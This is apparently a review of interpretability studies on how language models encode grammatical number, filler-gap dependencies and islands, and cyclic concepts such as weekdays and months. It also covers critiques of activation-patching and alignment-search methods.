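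Pythia's agreement errors resemble people's. In "The lawyers that the minister …", the next verb should agree with "minister", but the plural "lawyers" tends to distract Pythia. A singular "lawyer" before "ministers" distracts it less. People similarly say "The key to the cabinets are" more readily than "The keys to the cabinet is", which psycholinguists have explained by treating plural as the marked value. The cause can be observed in Pythia, which copies a feature for plural verbs onto every word of the relative clause, including words where it leads to errors. Removing the feature from the last word eliminated much of the distraction.

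### What else could produce the asymmetry

The sparse autoencoder may be responsible for the lack of singular entries. Suppose that singular nouns have a coordinate of −1 in some direction and plural nouns have 1. An autoencoder reconstructs a vector by adding entries, which normally have positive values, to a fixed offset. It can reconstruct both coordinates perfectly with an offset of −1 and an entry of size 2 for plural nouns, or with an offset of 1 and an entry of size 2 in the opposite direction for singular nouns. Because training penalises active entries, the autoencoder will tend to give an entry to whichever value is rarer. An underlying binary contrast could therefore look privative in the autoencoder's entries.

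In Hao and Linzen's results for BERT, reflection about zero evidently flipped many singular subjects, which it would have left unchanged if their coordinate were zero. This doesn't settle the matter either, because where zero lies in the space is partly an accident of training.

The difference in strength needs another explanation. If the verb preference were a weighted sum of the entries, adding an entry would have the same strength as removing it, so any difference must come from how the entries combine. Suppose a model produces a plural verb only when two plural entries are both present. Removing either one from a plural subject then changes the verb, but adding just one to a singular subject has no effect. If either entry is enough, adding one changes the verb but removing one does not. For the relative-clause sentences, Pythia has eight such entries, whose strengths add up to 3.6 for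 removal but only 0.8 for addition, which suggests that several must be present together to have much effect. Llama has only two, and the stronger one has more effect when added than when removed. The difference in strength may therefore depend more on how each model combines its features than on which value is marked.

Solinsky and Pakhomov think the asymmetry probably comes from the training text. If singular verbs are more common, a model that lacks information about the subject's number should predict a singular verb, which would look like a grammatical default. Training a model on text where most subjects are plural would test this. If frequency is the cause, the default should become plural, even after subjects without number such as "That they left early".

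### Does the intervention change only number?

Interventions on number can fail by leaving some of the old value behind or by changing other information too. Removing one linear probe's direction after another can leave some of the old value behind because it removes only what a linear probe can find. Suppose singular nouns lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and plural nouns at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No linear probe can separate them reliably, but the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every singular noun and −1 for every plural one, so a later layer could still use this information.

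Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, measured both problems with two probes that played no part in the interventions. One reads the number of the subject and the other the number of a second noun, such as "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet", or its absence. Completeness is the probability that the first probe gives to the intended new value. Selectivity is

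1 − (change in the second probe's answer) / (largest possible change)

If that probe's probabilities for none, singular and plural go from 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the change is 0.2. The largest possible change is 0.9, which would happen if all the probability moved to plural, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.9, or about 0.78. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two measures, so it is high only if both are high.

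The table shows the results for sentences from Wikipedia. AlterRep, from 2021, is the reflection method that Hao and Linzen built on. FGSM and PGD change the hidden state to flip a probe's output, FGSM in one step and PGD in several. HDMI, the team's own method, intervenes without a probe by pushing the final hidden state towards the other verb form.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: completeness | Llama-3-8B: selectivity | Pythia-70m: completeness | Pythia-70m: selectivity |
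|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

In Pythia, AlterRep changed the subject's number almost perfectly, but it also badly disturbed the information about the second noun. The disturbance is plausible if the model encodes the number of both nouns along similar directions. Hao and Linzen reported no side effects, but they had checked only words other than nouns and verbs, so the two results don't conflict. Selectivity alone is not enough, because an intervention that changes very little, like FGSM in Pythia, will rarely disturb anything else.

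HDMI has the best overall scores on these sentences but is the least informative about how a model represents grammatical number. At the last layer, it adds a multiple of the unembedding vector for "are" minus that for "is". Because a model scores each word by a dot product with its unembedding vector, this makes "are" more likely relative to "is" in any model, even one that has learned nothing about plural subjects.

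### Is it the route the model normally takes?

Solinsky and Pakhomov found a clear example of this problem in Pythia-70m. Adding one feature to the last word of sentences like "The man that the dog sees" strongly and consistently made plural verbs more likely. But in unaltered sentences, the feature tracked whether the inner noun, "dog", was singular or plural, and the model did not use it for agreement with "man". They now require a candidate feature to take clearly different values in normal singular and plural sentences, and to have an effect when they change it.

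By that standard, the evidence for number is unusually good. The subject's number predicts the coordinates in unaltered sentences, and reversing the coordinates switches the verb between singular and plural. Xun, by contrast, found almost no effect from pushing hidden states along directions that a probe could read nearly perfectly. Distributed alignment search would be a further check, because it replaces a coordinate with one from a real sentence and so avoids the extreme values that some of these experiments used.

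The least understood step is how a model selects the right noun. In "The keys to the cabinet", the hidden states contain both a plural and a singular, and grammar determines which one the verb agrees with. Solinsky and Pakhomov identified an attention head in Pythia that carries 56% of the influence of a plural subject on the main feature for plural verbs. They expected its query and key vectors to contain a feature for "subject of the verb". To test this, they removed entries of the autoencoder's dictionary from the query one at a time. This weakened the connection by more than half for 11.0% of the entries, compared with 11.6% for random directions. The dictionary was therefore no better than chance at showing how the head finds the subject.

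## What questions like "what did she see" reveal about shared grammar

A question such as "What did she see?" involves a more complicated relation than verb agreement, which depends on one feature of one noun. "What" comes first, but it is the object of "see", and objects normally follow the verb, as in "She saw it". Linguists call "what" the filler, the empty position after "see" the gap, and the link between them a filler-gap dependency. The filler and the gap can be far apart, as in "What did the teacher say that the student saw?"

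The same link occurs in constructions that look different, such as relative clauses ("the bird that she saw"), clefts ("It was the bird that she saw") and topicalisation ("The bird, she saw"). Many linguistic theories treat these as instances of one abstract pattern. If a language model also represents them this way, a direction that controls gaps in questions should also control gaps in clefts.

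### Islands and the argument for innate knowledge

Some phrases don't allow a gap. "I know what she hates art and loves" is understandable but sounds wrong. Linguists call such phrases islands because the gap is stranded in them. John Robert Ross described several kinds in 1967. His Coordinate Structure Constraint rules out this example because the gap is in only one of the two phrases joined by "and".

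Islands matter in a long-running argument about how children learn language. Children hear what people say but are rarely told which sentences nobody would say, and filler-gap sentences are fairly rare. A child who generalised from them might conclude that a gap can go anywhere, yet English-speaking adults reject gaps in many islands. According to the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, children must therefore start with some innate knowledge of grammar. Cedric Boeckx wrote in 2012 that analyses of islands may be the best argument for a "domain-specific mental module for language". Other linguists attribute islands to the limits of human processing or to the way speakers present information in conversation.

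The constraint also has exceptions. Most people accept "I know what she looked down and saw", even though it too has a gap in only one of two joined phrases. Transformers have no built-in rules about gaps, so a model that treats both sentences as people do has learned the difference from text.

### Swapping one coordinate between two sentences

An interchange intervention is another name for activation patching. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which part of a hidden state to copy from one run into another. For filler-gap dependencies it works as follows:

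1. Researchers write minimal pairs. "I know what she saw" can end there, so the next token should be a full stop. "I know that she saw" needs an object such as "it". In this example, "what" is in the source sentence and "that" is in the base sentence.
2. They run the model on both sentences and record the hidden states s (source) and b (base) at the same layer and position, for example at "saw".
3. They replace b with b + [(s − b) · a] a, where a is a direction of length 1, and let the model finish the base sentence.
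4. They adjust a by gradient descent until the swap makes the source's next token as likely as possible. The model itself does not change.

With a = (0.6, 0.8), b = (2, 1) and s = (1, 8), the base b has coordinate 2 along a and the source s has coordinate 7. The swap adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) to b and gives (5, 5), whose coordinate along a is 7. The part of b at right angles to a stays the same.

To score the result, researchers compare the odds of the two next tokens before and after the swap:

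score = log [P(it) / P(.)] before + log [P(.) / P(it)] after

Suppose "it" is 20 times as likely as a full stop before the swap, and the full stop is 10 times as likely as "it" afterwards. The score is then log 20 + log 10, or about 5.3. A score of zero means the swap had no effect. The score can be positive even if "it" remains more likely than the full stop. For example, if the swap reduces the odds in favour of "it" from 20 to 2, the score is 2.3.

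A search over thousands of possible directions might find one that changes the output even if the model doesn't normally use it to keep track of gaps. In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) therefore train a second direction on the same pairs with the labels flipped, so that copying from "I know what she saw" should make "it" more likely. They subtract the second direction's score from the first's. If the two scores were equal, the search would have shown only that the sentences differ and that the output is easy to change either way.

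### Does one direction work for seven constructions?

*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tested whether a direction learned from some constructions works on others. The last column shows how often each construction occurs in 16,622 sentences of web text.

| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap | Occurrences |
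|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question, "know" | I know who the man liked | I know that the man liked | 308, with "wonder" |
| Embedded question, "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked | I wonder if the man liked | (counted above) |
| Main question | Who did the man like | Did the man like | 82 |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked | The boy and the man liked | 504 |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | It was clear that the man liked | 20 |
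| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked | That the man liked | 6 |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked | Actually, the man liked | 6 |

Researchers trained directions in Pythia-1.4b on every filler-gap construction but one, then tested them on the held-out construction. As controls, they applied the same directions to subject-verb agreement and to sentences in which the next token depends on whether the verb takes an object. In single-clause sentences, the directions had a significantly larger effect on the held-out construction than on either control, at every position. Two larger Pythia models gave similar results.

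The effect also depended on animacy, meaning whether the filler refers to a person ("who") or a thing ("what"). The next table gives the scores predicted by the regression that Boguraev and colleagues fitted to their results.

| Test sentences | Swap at the filler | Swap at the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Construction in training, same animacy | 4.0 | 11.6 |
| New construction, same animacy | 2.0 | 10.8 |
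| Construction in training, different animacy | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| New construction, different animacy | 0.5 | 6.8 |

Changing the animacy thus weakens the effect more than changing the construction does, although the usual linguistic accounts make no such distinction. Boguraev and colleagues compare this with the "lexical boost" in people, who reuse a sentence structure more readily when the words are also repeated. A less interesting possibility is that the direction partly suppresses one particular word, since in four of the seven constructions changing the animacy also changes the competing next token from "him" to "it".

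Boguraev and colleagues also trained directions on single constructions. These directions tended to transfer better to rare constructions than to common ones, and those trained on common constructions transferred slightly better to others. The researchers propose that embedded questions are frequent enough for a model to develop a robust mechanism for them, which it then reuses for rare constructions such as pseudo-clefts. But transfer to topicalisation is weak even though it is rare, and relative clauses transfer poorly to others even though they are the most common construction. The researchers attribute both exceptions to linguistic dissimilarity, because relative clauses attach to a noun and topicalisation fronts a whole phrase. Similarity did predict transfer in a separate regression. Still, with so few constructions, two exceptions leave the evidence for an effect of frequency rather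 weak.

Directions learned from sentences with one clause transferred only partly to sentences with two clauses, such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". They worked up to "nurse", before there is any sign of a second clause. The effect dropped at "said" and recovered at "liked", where the gap can occur. The filler "who" is still without a gap at all of these words, so the model apparently doesn't represent that open dependency the same way throughout.

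### Three attention heads

In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) looked for the components behind this transfer. They swapped the whole output of one attention head or feed-forward layer at a time, which requires no training. In Pythia-1B, the same three heads, two in layer 7 and one in layer 9, stood out across the seven constructions. These heads carry information about the filler to the verb. Kumon and Yanaka found no comparable shared mechanism for words such as "any", which normally need a negation, a question or a similar context, as in "No student liked any".

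They then multiplied the output of the three heads by up to 1.5. Pythia's accuracy on a standard grammar test rose or stayed the same for sentences with filler-gap dependencies, including kinds of gap they had not used to find the heads. Accuracy also rose noticeably on islands and on sentences with words such as "any". For agreement, it rose only on sentences with a phrase or clause between the subject and the verb, so the heads may help with long-distance grammatical links in general.

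The experiments also offer better evidence that frequency matters. For embedded questions, the effect of swapping hidden states was close to its final strength by step 4,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps. At step 10,000, the effect for the much rarer pseudo-clefts was still below its final strength.

### When "and" blocks the gap

For their study of islands, Boguraev and Mahowald used ratings that Abigail Fergus and colleagues published in 2025. 442 people had rated questions such as "What did she bake cookies and win?" on a scale from 1 to 7. The questions used 46 pairs of verb phrases, and each pair received about twenty ratings. Boguraev and Mahowald kept 33 pairs and turned them into templates such as "I know what she baked cookies and won", assuming that the ratings would also apply to the new wording.

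They measured how strongly a model expects a gap with surprisal, S, the negative logarithm of a token's probability. If the model connects "what" with a gap after the last verb, "what" should make "it" more surprising there and a full stop less surprising. The licensing score adds the two effects:

[S(it | what) − S(it | that)] + [S(. | that) − S(. | what)]

For example, if "what" raises the surprisal of "it" from 2 to 6 and lowers that of the full stop from 5 to 2, the score is 4 + 3 = 7.

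| "I know what she …" | Human rating | GPT-2 | Pythia-410m | Qwen2-0.5b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| looked down and saw | 6.29 | 6.75 | 5.68 | 4.90 |
| ran out and got | 5.89 | 2.99 | 5.48 | 4.69 |
| drove to the market and bought | 5.24 | 4.29 | 3.13 | 4.66 |
| cooked dinner and read | 2.76 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 1.17 |
| ate candy and developed | 2.11 | −0.76 | 0.19 | 1.34 |
| picked strawberries and wrote | 1.89 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.59 |

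Boguraev and Mahowald tested 25 models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. Across the 33 templates, the correlation between licensing scores and human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80. Part of this correlation must come from the large difference between clearly good and clearly bad sentences. Among eight highly rated templates for which the paper lists the numbers, the correlation is about 0.1 for GPT-2, 0.7 for Pythia-410m and 0.5 for Qwen2-0.5b. But eight templates with similar ratings aren't enough to establish how well the models match small differences in human ratings.

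Boguraev and Mahowald then studied the mechanism in the three models in the table. They learned a direction from ordinary questions such as "I saw what she got" and applied it to the island templates. The higher a template's licensing score, the more the direction changed the prediction. They conclude that models handle the acceptable sentences with their usual filler-gap mechanism, and that islands block this mechanism to varying degrees.

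This correlation is less informative than it looks. If a swap replaced the entire final hidden state at the last word, the base sentence would simply get the source's predictions. The intervention score would then be

log P(it | that) − log P(. | that) + log P(. | what) − log P(it | what)

which is exactly the licensing score. Any direction that carries a fairly constant share of the difference between "what" and "that" will therefore produce a correlation. The result does support a shared mechanism, because a direction learned from ordinary questions could have carried none of that difference. It adds little evidence of blocking beyond the fact that the models expect a gap less strongly in islands.

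In a third experiment, Boguraev and Mahowald looked for the blocking itself. They chose eight acceptable and eight unacceptable templates and learned directions that make an island behave like an acceptable sentence. For example, the base might be "I saw what she baked cookies and won" and the source "I saw what she looked down and saw", and the swap had to make a full stop likely after the base. They swapped only from acceptable sentences into islands, because an island has no grammatical continuation to use as a target. The directions also worked on templates left out of training. The positions of all 33 templates along these directions correlated strongly with the licensing scores, and intermediate templates fell between the acceptable and unacceptable ones.

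In Pythia and Qwen2, the swap had only weak effects before the last verb. In GPT-2, it already had a strong effect within the first verb phrase, before the second verb had appeared. Boguraev and Mahowald suggest that the first phrase contains clues to acceptability. Using only the static embeddings of that phrase, a simple classifier separated the acceptable from the unacceptable among the sixteen training templates with 100% accuracy.

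One such clue in their list is whether the first phrase has a direct object. None of the eight acceptable templates has one there ("looked down", "went home", "woke up"), while all eight unacceptable ones do ("baked cookies", "read a magazine", "played soccer"). A direction that encodes only whether the first verb has an object would separate the two groups perfectly. Boguraev and Mahowald acknowledge that they can't rule out such explanations.

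### Two kinds of "and"

To find out what the blocking direction represents, Boguraev and Mahowald ran GPT-2 on 100,000 short fragments of books from Project Gutenberg and sorted them by position along the direction learned at "and" in layer 6. Phrases such as "crept up and stolen" and "look up and see" were near the acceptable end, while "meat and bread" and "books and papers" were near the island end. Other words followed the same pattern, with "to" and "for" near the acceptable end and "or" and "nor" near the island end.

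This led them to hypothesize that "and" expresses a relation between events, such as sequence or purpose, in the acceptable sentences, but works more like the logical "and" in islands, where it means only that both things are true. Ross had a similar idea, and derived "went to the store and bought" from "went to the store to buy". Andrew Kehler argued in 2002 that gaps are possible when one event follows or causes the other, but not when the two are merely parallel. The new hypothesis differs in locating the contrast in the meaning of "and" and treating it as a matter of degree.

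The fragments support this only weakly. GPT-2 processes "and" without access to the words that follow. After "baked cookies and", the next word could be another noun, as in "baked cookies and cakes", whereas after "looked down and" it will probably be a verb. The direction may therefore encode which kind of word the model predicts next, which would also explain why "meat and bread" ended up near the islands.

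Only experiments with people can show whether speakers make the distinction. Boguraev and Mahowald propose using syntactic priming, in which people process a structure more easily after a similar one. If the hypothesis is right, people should process "went out and got" more like "riding up to him", a phrase from the acceptable end, than like "drank whiskey and ate". The experiment would also need sequences of events whose first verb has an object, such as "took the bus and bought", and unrelated events whose first verb has none, such as "sneezed and bought". Otherwise, the object could again explain a positive result.

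### Learning from as much text as a child hears

Models such as Pythia learn from far more text than any child hears. In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) applied DAS to a model the size of GPT-2 small, trained on about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child hears by age 12. The training text included transcribed conversations, speech to children and subtitles from children's television. Desai and Nair tested main questions and topicalisation at 19 stages of training.

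The highest score for questions was about 0.8 after 1 million tokens, about 3 after 10 million and 10.6 after 100 million. At that last stage, directions also transferred between the constructions, with a score of 7.8 from topicalisation to questions and 6.2 the other way. Desai and Nair had expected the common construction to transfer better. The asymmetry disappeared with further training, so it may reflect this stage of learning more than frequency.

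Children show sensitivity to filler-gap dependencies at about 18 months. After 10 million words, which Desai and Nair associate with ages two to five, the model's effects were still weak. They conclude that children need language-specific biases in addition to general statistical learning. The model does seem slow, but the comparison is loose, because nobody has a DAS score for an 18-month-old and it is unclear how high the model's score would have to be to indicate the same sensitivity. Children also learn from speech, sight and contact with other people, none of which the model had, so its slowness doesn't show that what it lacks is specific to language.

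### Transfer between languages

If models represent filler-gap dependencies abstractly, the same direction might work in several languages, as some dictionary entries for number do. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) tested this in four models and a total of fifteen languages. They studied number agreement, pronoun gender, and embedded questions such as English "I know what she saw". For each, they learned a direction in one language and applied it to the others.

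Transfer between languages was consistently stronger than on controls with unrelated labels or a different grammatical phenomenon. The researchers measured the typological distance between two languages as the cosine distance between lists of their syntactic properties, and greater distance predicted weaker transfer at every position they tested. For filler-gap sentences, belonging to the same language family made no significant difference, although the sample of languages was less varied.

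The amount of training data, which the researchers could estimate for one model, didn't explain the pattern well. Languages that transferred strongly to others also tended to receive strong transfer, and these were the languages most similar to the rest of the sample. For filler-gap sentences, this similarity correlated with overall transfer at 0.75, compared with 0.20 for the amount of data. These figures are based on at most 13 languages.

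Languages with similar syntax also share more tokens and more related words, and the study couldn't separate their effects on transfer. Shared tokens can't be the whole explanation, since directions also transferred between languages with different scripts. The researchers suggest testing whether, in bilingual people, a sentence in one language primes a similar structure in the other more strongly when the models show more transfer between the two languages.

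### Effects through inactive pathways

All these studies assume that if swapping a direction changes the output, the model normally uses that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this assumption can fail. Their smallest example is a network that turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and computes its output as twice the second number plus the third, so the output is always x. The first number varies with the input but can't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

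When the network runs on 1, its hidden state is (1, 0, 1). If we replace this state's coordinate along the diagonal between the first two axes with the coordinate from a run on 5, the hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output the network gives for an input of 5, even though the swap didn't change the third number, which normally carries the signal. Instead, variation in the first number, which is disconnected from the output, activated the normally dormant second number.

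Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John met for lunch, John handed a book to", where the answer is "Mary". They used DAS to find directions that represent the order of the names. The table shows how much a swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

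| Site of the swap | Learned direction | Without its disconnected part | Everything at that site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the feed-forward layer | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after it | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

Swapping one direction inside the feed-forward layer nearly halved the preference, but swapping everything inside the layer didn't reduce it at all. Most of that direction's effect evidently comes from a pathway that is inactive in normal runs. The direction in the residual stream passes the same check.

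Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that in the small network, the direction of the third number also fails the check, even though it is obviously correct. Removing the part of this direction that can't affect the output leaves only 20% of its effect, so the swap from 5 gives 1.8 instead of 5. They add that the suspicious direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as a failure to find anything.

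Wu and colleagues are right that the check can reject a good direction. The comparison with a swap of everything at the site is harder to dismiss. If swapping the whole layer has no effect, a direction within it that does have an effect can't represent what the layer normally contributes. The 2025 filler-gap study used the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely. The study of islands used the residual stream for its analysis of "and", but it also learned directions inside feed-forward layers, and those results would benefit from the comparison.

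### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

DAS assumes that the model encodes a property along straight lines. One could drop this assumption by using a curved map to transform the hidden state, swapping some of the resulting numbers and then reversing the transformation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that this method is meaningless if the map can be any reversible function. Under fairly mild assumptions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some map makes the network appear to implement the algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different hidden states, as they almost surely do in text-generating transformers. A flexible enough map can then use each hidden state as a label for its input and work like a lookup table.

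The problem also arises in practice. On the task with Mary and John, Sutter and colleagues trained curved maps on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task, and the swaps produced the intended answer 100% of the time. Linear maps came close to 100% only in the fully trained model. The filler-gap studies largely avoid the problem because they swap a single linear coordinate. But their results still depend on the assumption of linearity, and failing to find a direction wouldn't show that the information is absent.

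Even a linear direction can fit its training sentences too closely. When Kumon and Yanaka tested DAS on sentences with new vocabulary and a different template, its directions did not generalise, whereas swapping whole components gave consistent results on both sets. The directions in the other English studies may therefore be partly specific to their templates, but the case for a shared filler-gap mechanism doesn't depend on them alone, because the three attention heads were found without any training. The multilingual study also tested its directions with next words that differed from those in training, and the directions for agreement and filler-gap sentences mostly still worked better than the controls.

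## The circle of weekdays and months

A line can represent a contrast such as singular and plural, but a circle is better for the days of the week, because a line from Monday to Sunday would put those two days far apart even though Monday follows Sunday. Linguists who study word meaning call such words a cyclic set. Several language models place the weekdays and months on circles, which would be convenient for working out dates. However, the model that researchers have examined in most detail works out dates by ordinary addition instead.

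### Finding the circles

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) questioned the part of the linear representation hypothesis that assigns every concept a single direction. They first had to distinguish a two-dimensional feature from two separate features plotted together. Latitude and longitude, for example, can vary independently and be studied separately. On a circle, the coordinates constrain each other. When the horizontal coordinate is at its maximum, the vertical one must be zero, and rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence.

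"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" used sparse autoencoders to search for circular features. An autoencoder has to cover a circle with many similar dictionary entries, so the paper grouped the entries by cosine similarity and reconstructed the hidden states from one group at a time. In layer 7 of GPT-2, separate groups showed the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order around a circle. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months.

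Engels and colleagues picked out these groups by eye and plotted the components in which the circle was clearest, usually the second and third. This selection can't explain the result, because seven words at random angles would be in calendar order, clockwise or anticlockwise, only once in 360 cases, and twelve words about once in 20 million.

They then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", and took the most probable weekday or month as the answer.

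| Model | Weekday questions right, out of 49 | Month questions right, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing at random | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than chance, so having a circle is not enough to answer the questions.

### Moving a day around the circle

To test whether the two better models use their circles, Engels and colleagues changed the hidden state at the weekday or month in the question:

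1. They reduced the hidden states to their five main components and trained a linear probe to map each weekday to its ideal point on a circle, (cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7)) for day number n.
2. In a question about Monday, they replaced Monday's point with the ideal point for another day, such as Thursday.
3. They set everything outside the circle to its average over all the questions, so that no other copy of "Monday" remained in that hidden state.
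4. They measured how far the model's preference moved from the old answer to the new one. For "two days from Monday", it should move from Wednesday to Saturday.

In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the entire hidden state. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day or month to the last token of the question. In layer 8 of Mistral, the plane the autoencoder found worked nearly as well as the probe's plane. It also worked in layer 6, where the probe trained on layer 8 had no useful effect.

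Engels and colleagues also tested points inside and outside the circle. In layer 5 of Mistral, the answer depended mainly on a point's angle and much less on its distance from the centre. The circle can also represent times between the days. In layer 30, "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" did.

Later layers can therefore identify the day from its position on the circle. But the experiment changed only the input to the calculation, so it doesn't show how the model adds the days. A model that converted Thursday's position to a number and added two would respond in the same way as one that rotated the point by two sevenths of a turn. The dependence on angle doesn't distinguish them either, because if later layers compare the point with seven evenly spaced directions, the best match also depends only on the angle.

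### Why word counts produce a circle

As with parallel offsets, the circular pattern can arise from word counts. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, observe that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. January and March are about as strongly associated as June and August. The dot products of word embeddings approximate a table of these associations, so the table largely determines the shape of the embeddings.

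The four seasons make a small example. Suppose the dot product of a season's vector with itself is 4, with either neighbouring season 2, and with the opposite season 1:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Summer | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Autumn | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Winter | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Each row is the one above it moved one place to the right. To find the principal components, we need patterns of four numbers that the table only rescales. One is a cosine wave sampled once per season, (1, 0, −1, 0). Multiplying each row by this wave and adding up gives 4 − 1 = 3 for spring, 2 − 2 = 0 for summer, 1 − 4 = −3 for autumn and 2 − 2 = 0 for winter, which is the wave times 3. The table also multiplies the sine wave (0, 1, 0, −1) by 3, but it multiplies the faster wave (1, −1, 1, −1) by only 1. It multiplies the constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) by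 9, but PCA removes that pattern by centring the points.

The cosine and sine waves are therefore the two main components, with equal variance. Scaled to the right length, they put spring at (1.22, 0), summer at (0, 1.22), autumn at (−1.22, 0) and winter at (0, −1.22), in order around a circle. The third component raises spring and autumn by 0.5 and lowers summer and winter by 0.5, which bends the circle into a saddle.

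For a cycle of N words, the wave that completes k turns per cycle is multiplied by

λₖ = Σ_d C(d) cos(2πkd/N)

where C(d) is the dot product of words d steps apart and the sum runs once around the cycle. Any cycle whose dot products depend only on distance has waves as its components, but the one-turn waves come first only if those products decline suitably. Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential decline fits the months well. In that case, with many words, the one-turn waves always have more variance than the two-turn waves, though never more than four times as much. A flat circle is thus an incomplete picture, and in three dimensions the months do form a saddle.

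Vectors calculated from English Wikipedia and hidden states in Gemma 2 2B both had the predicted shape. Historical years, which don't repeat, formed an open, rippled curve, with kinks around the two world wars because so many articles deal with those years. "May" was out of place among the static embeddings because it is also a verb. In Gemma, its position improved from layer to layer when the prompt made clear it was a month.

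### The circle without the months' own counts

The circle doesn't depend on sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues set all associations between months to their chance value and recalculated the embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order.

As with analogies, associations with the rest of the vocabulary are enough to recover the order of the months, because the time of year affects the use of many other words. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", while "beach" occurs more with "August". Even a table with only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words was sufficient. The number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not help.

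The theory covers word embeddings, not the training of transformers, so the match with Gemma is supporting evidence rather than proof. But the theory makes it unsurprising that GPT-2 has the circles and still gives wrong answers, because even a table of word counts, which involves no date arithmetic, yields a circle of months.

### The appeal of rotation

A circle would still be useful for date questions. If each month takes up 30 degrees, August, the eighth month, is at 240 degrees. Adding six months adds 180 degrees, giving 420, which is the same angle as 60 degrees, or February. The calculation needs no separate step for passing the end of the year. Neel Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that small transformers trained only on this kind of arithmetic do use circles, so it was reasonable to expect the same of large models.

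Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with questions about weekdays, months and hours, along with plain sums such as "6+8=". They found that the model uses a different method. For a month question, for example, it adds six and eight to get 14, and only later converts 14 to February.

The model's mistakes were a first hint that it was not using a rotation, which should work equally well across the new year. It answered every month question correctly when the month's number plus the offset was 12 or less, but only 55% when the sum was higher. Some of those harder questions had offsets of up to two years, but even with offsets of at most twelve months, the model correctly answered only about two thirds of the questions that passed December.

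This is weak evidence on its own. About half of the month questions that Engels and colleagues used also go past December, and the closely related Llama 3 8B answered 143 of the full set of 144 correctly. Their questions were worded differently, and they compared only the probabilities of the twelve months. The errors may therefore depend on how researchers ask and score the questions.

### What happens in layer 18

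Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find where the model combines the month and the offset. For each kind of question, they learned subspaces at the last token with 8 to 16 of the 4,096 dimensions. For example, copying the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December.

Just before the feed-forward step of layer 18, such swaps gave the predicted answer in 93% to 99% of cases for months, weekdays and hours. Just after it, the success rate for the input month dropped by about 80 percentage points. From there on, swapping the result worked instead, in 85% of cases for months and 98% for weekdays. The model evidently combines the two inputs in this one feed-forward step. Plain sums showed the same pattern, although their two inputs were harder to separate.

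The researchers then looked for the circle and found it at the word "August" throughout the model. At the last token, however, a circular probe couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the calculation. The probe searched only the five components with the most variance, so it might have missed a small circle that the model used.

### Swapping between dates and sums

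The transfer between tasks counters that objection. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February" regardless of the question. The transfer worked about as often for months as the model normally answers correctly, and at least 40% of the time for all three cyclic tasks.

In the other direction, they copied the result from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, and the model tended to answer "14". Across the month questions, it gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114. The swap never made the name of a month more likely.

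These swaps also distinguish a sum of 3 from a sum of 15. Both mean March, so they are the same point on a circle of twelve months. The model answered with different numbers depending on which sum was copied, so layer 18 holds more than a position on that circle. For month questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the swap still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases, so the model sometimes had the right sum even when it gave the wrong month.

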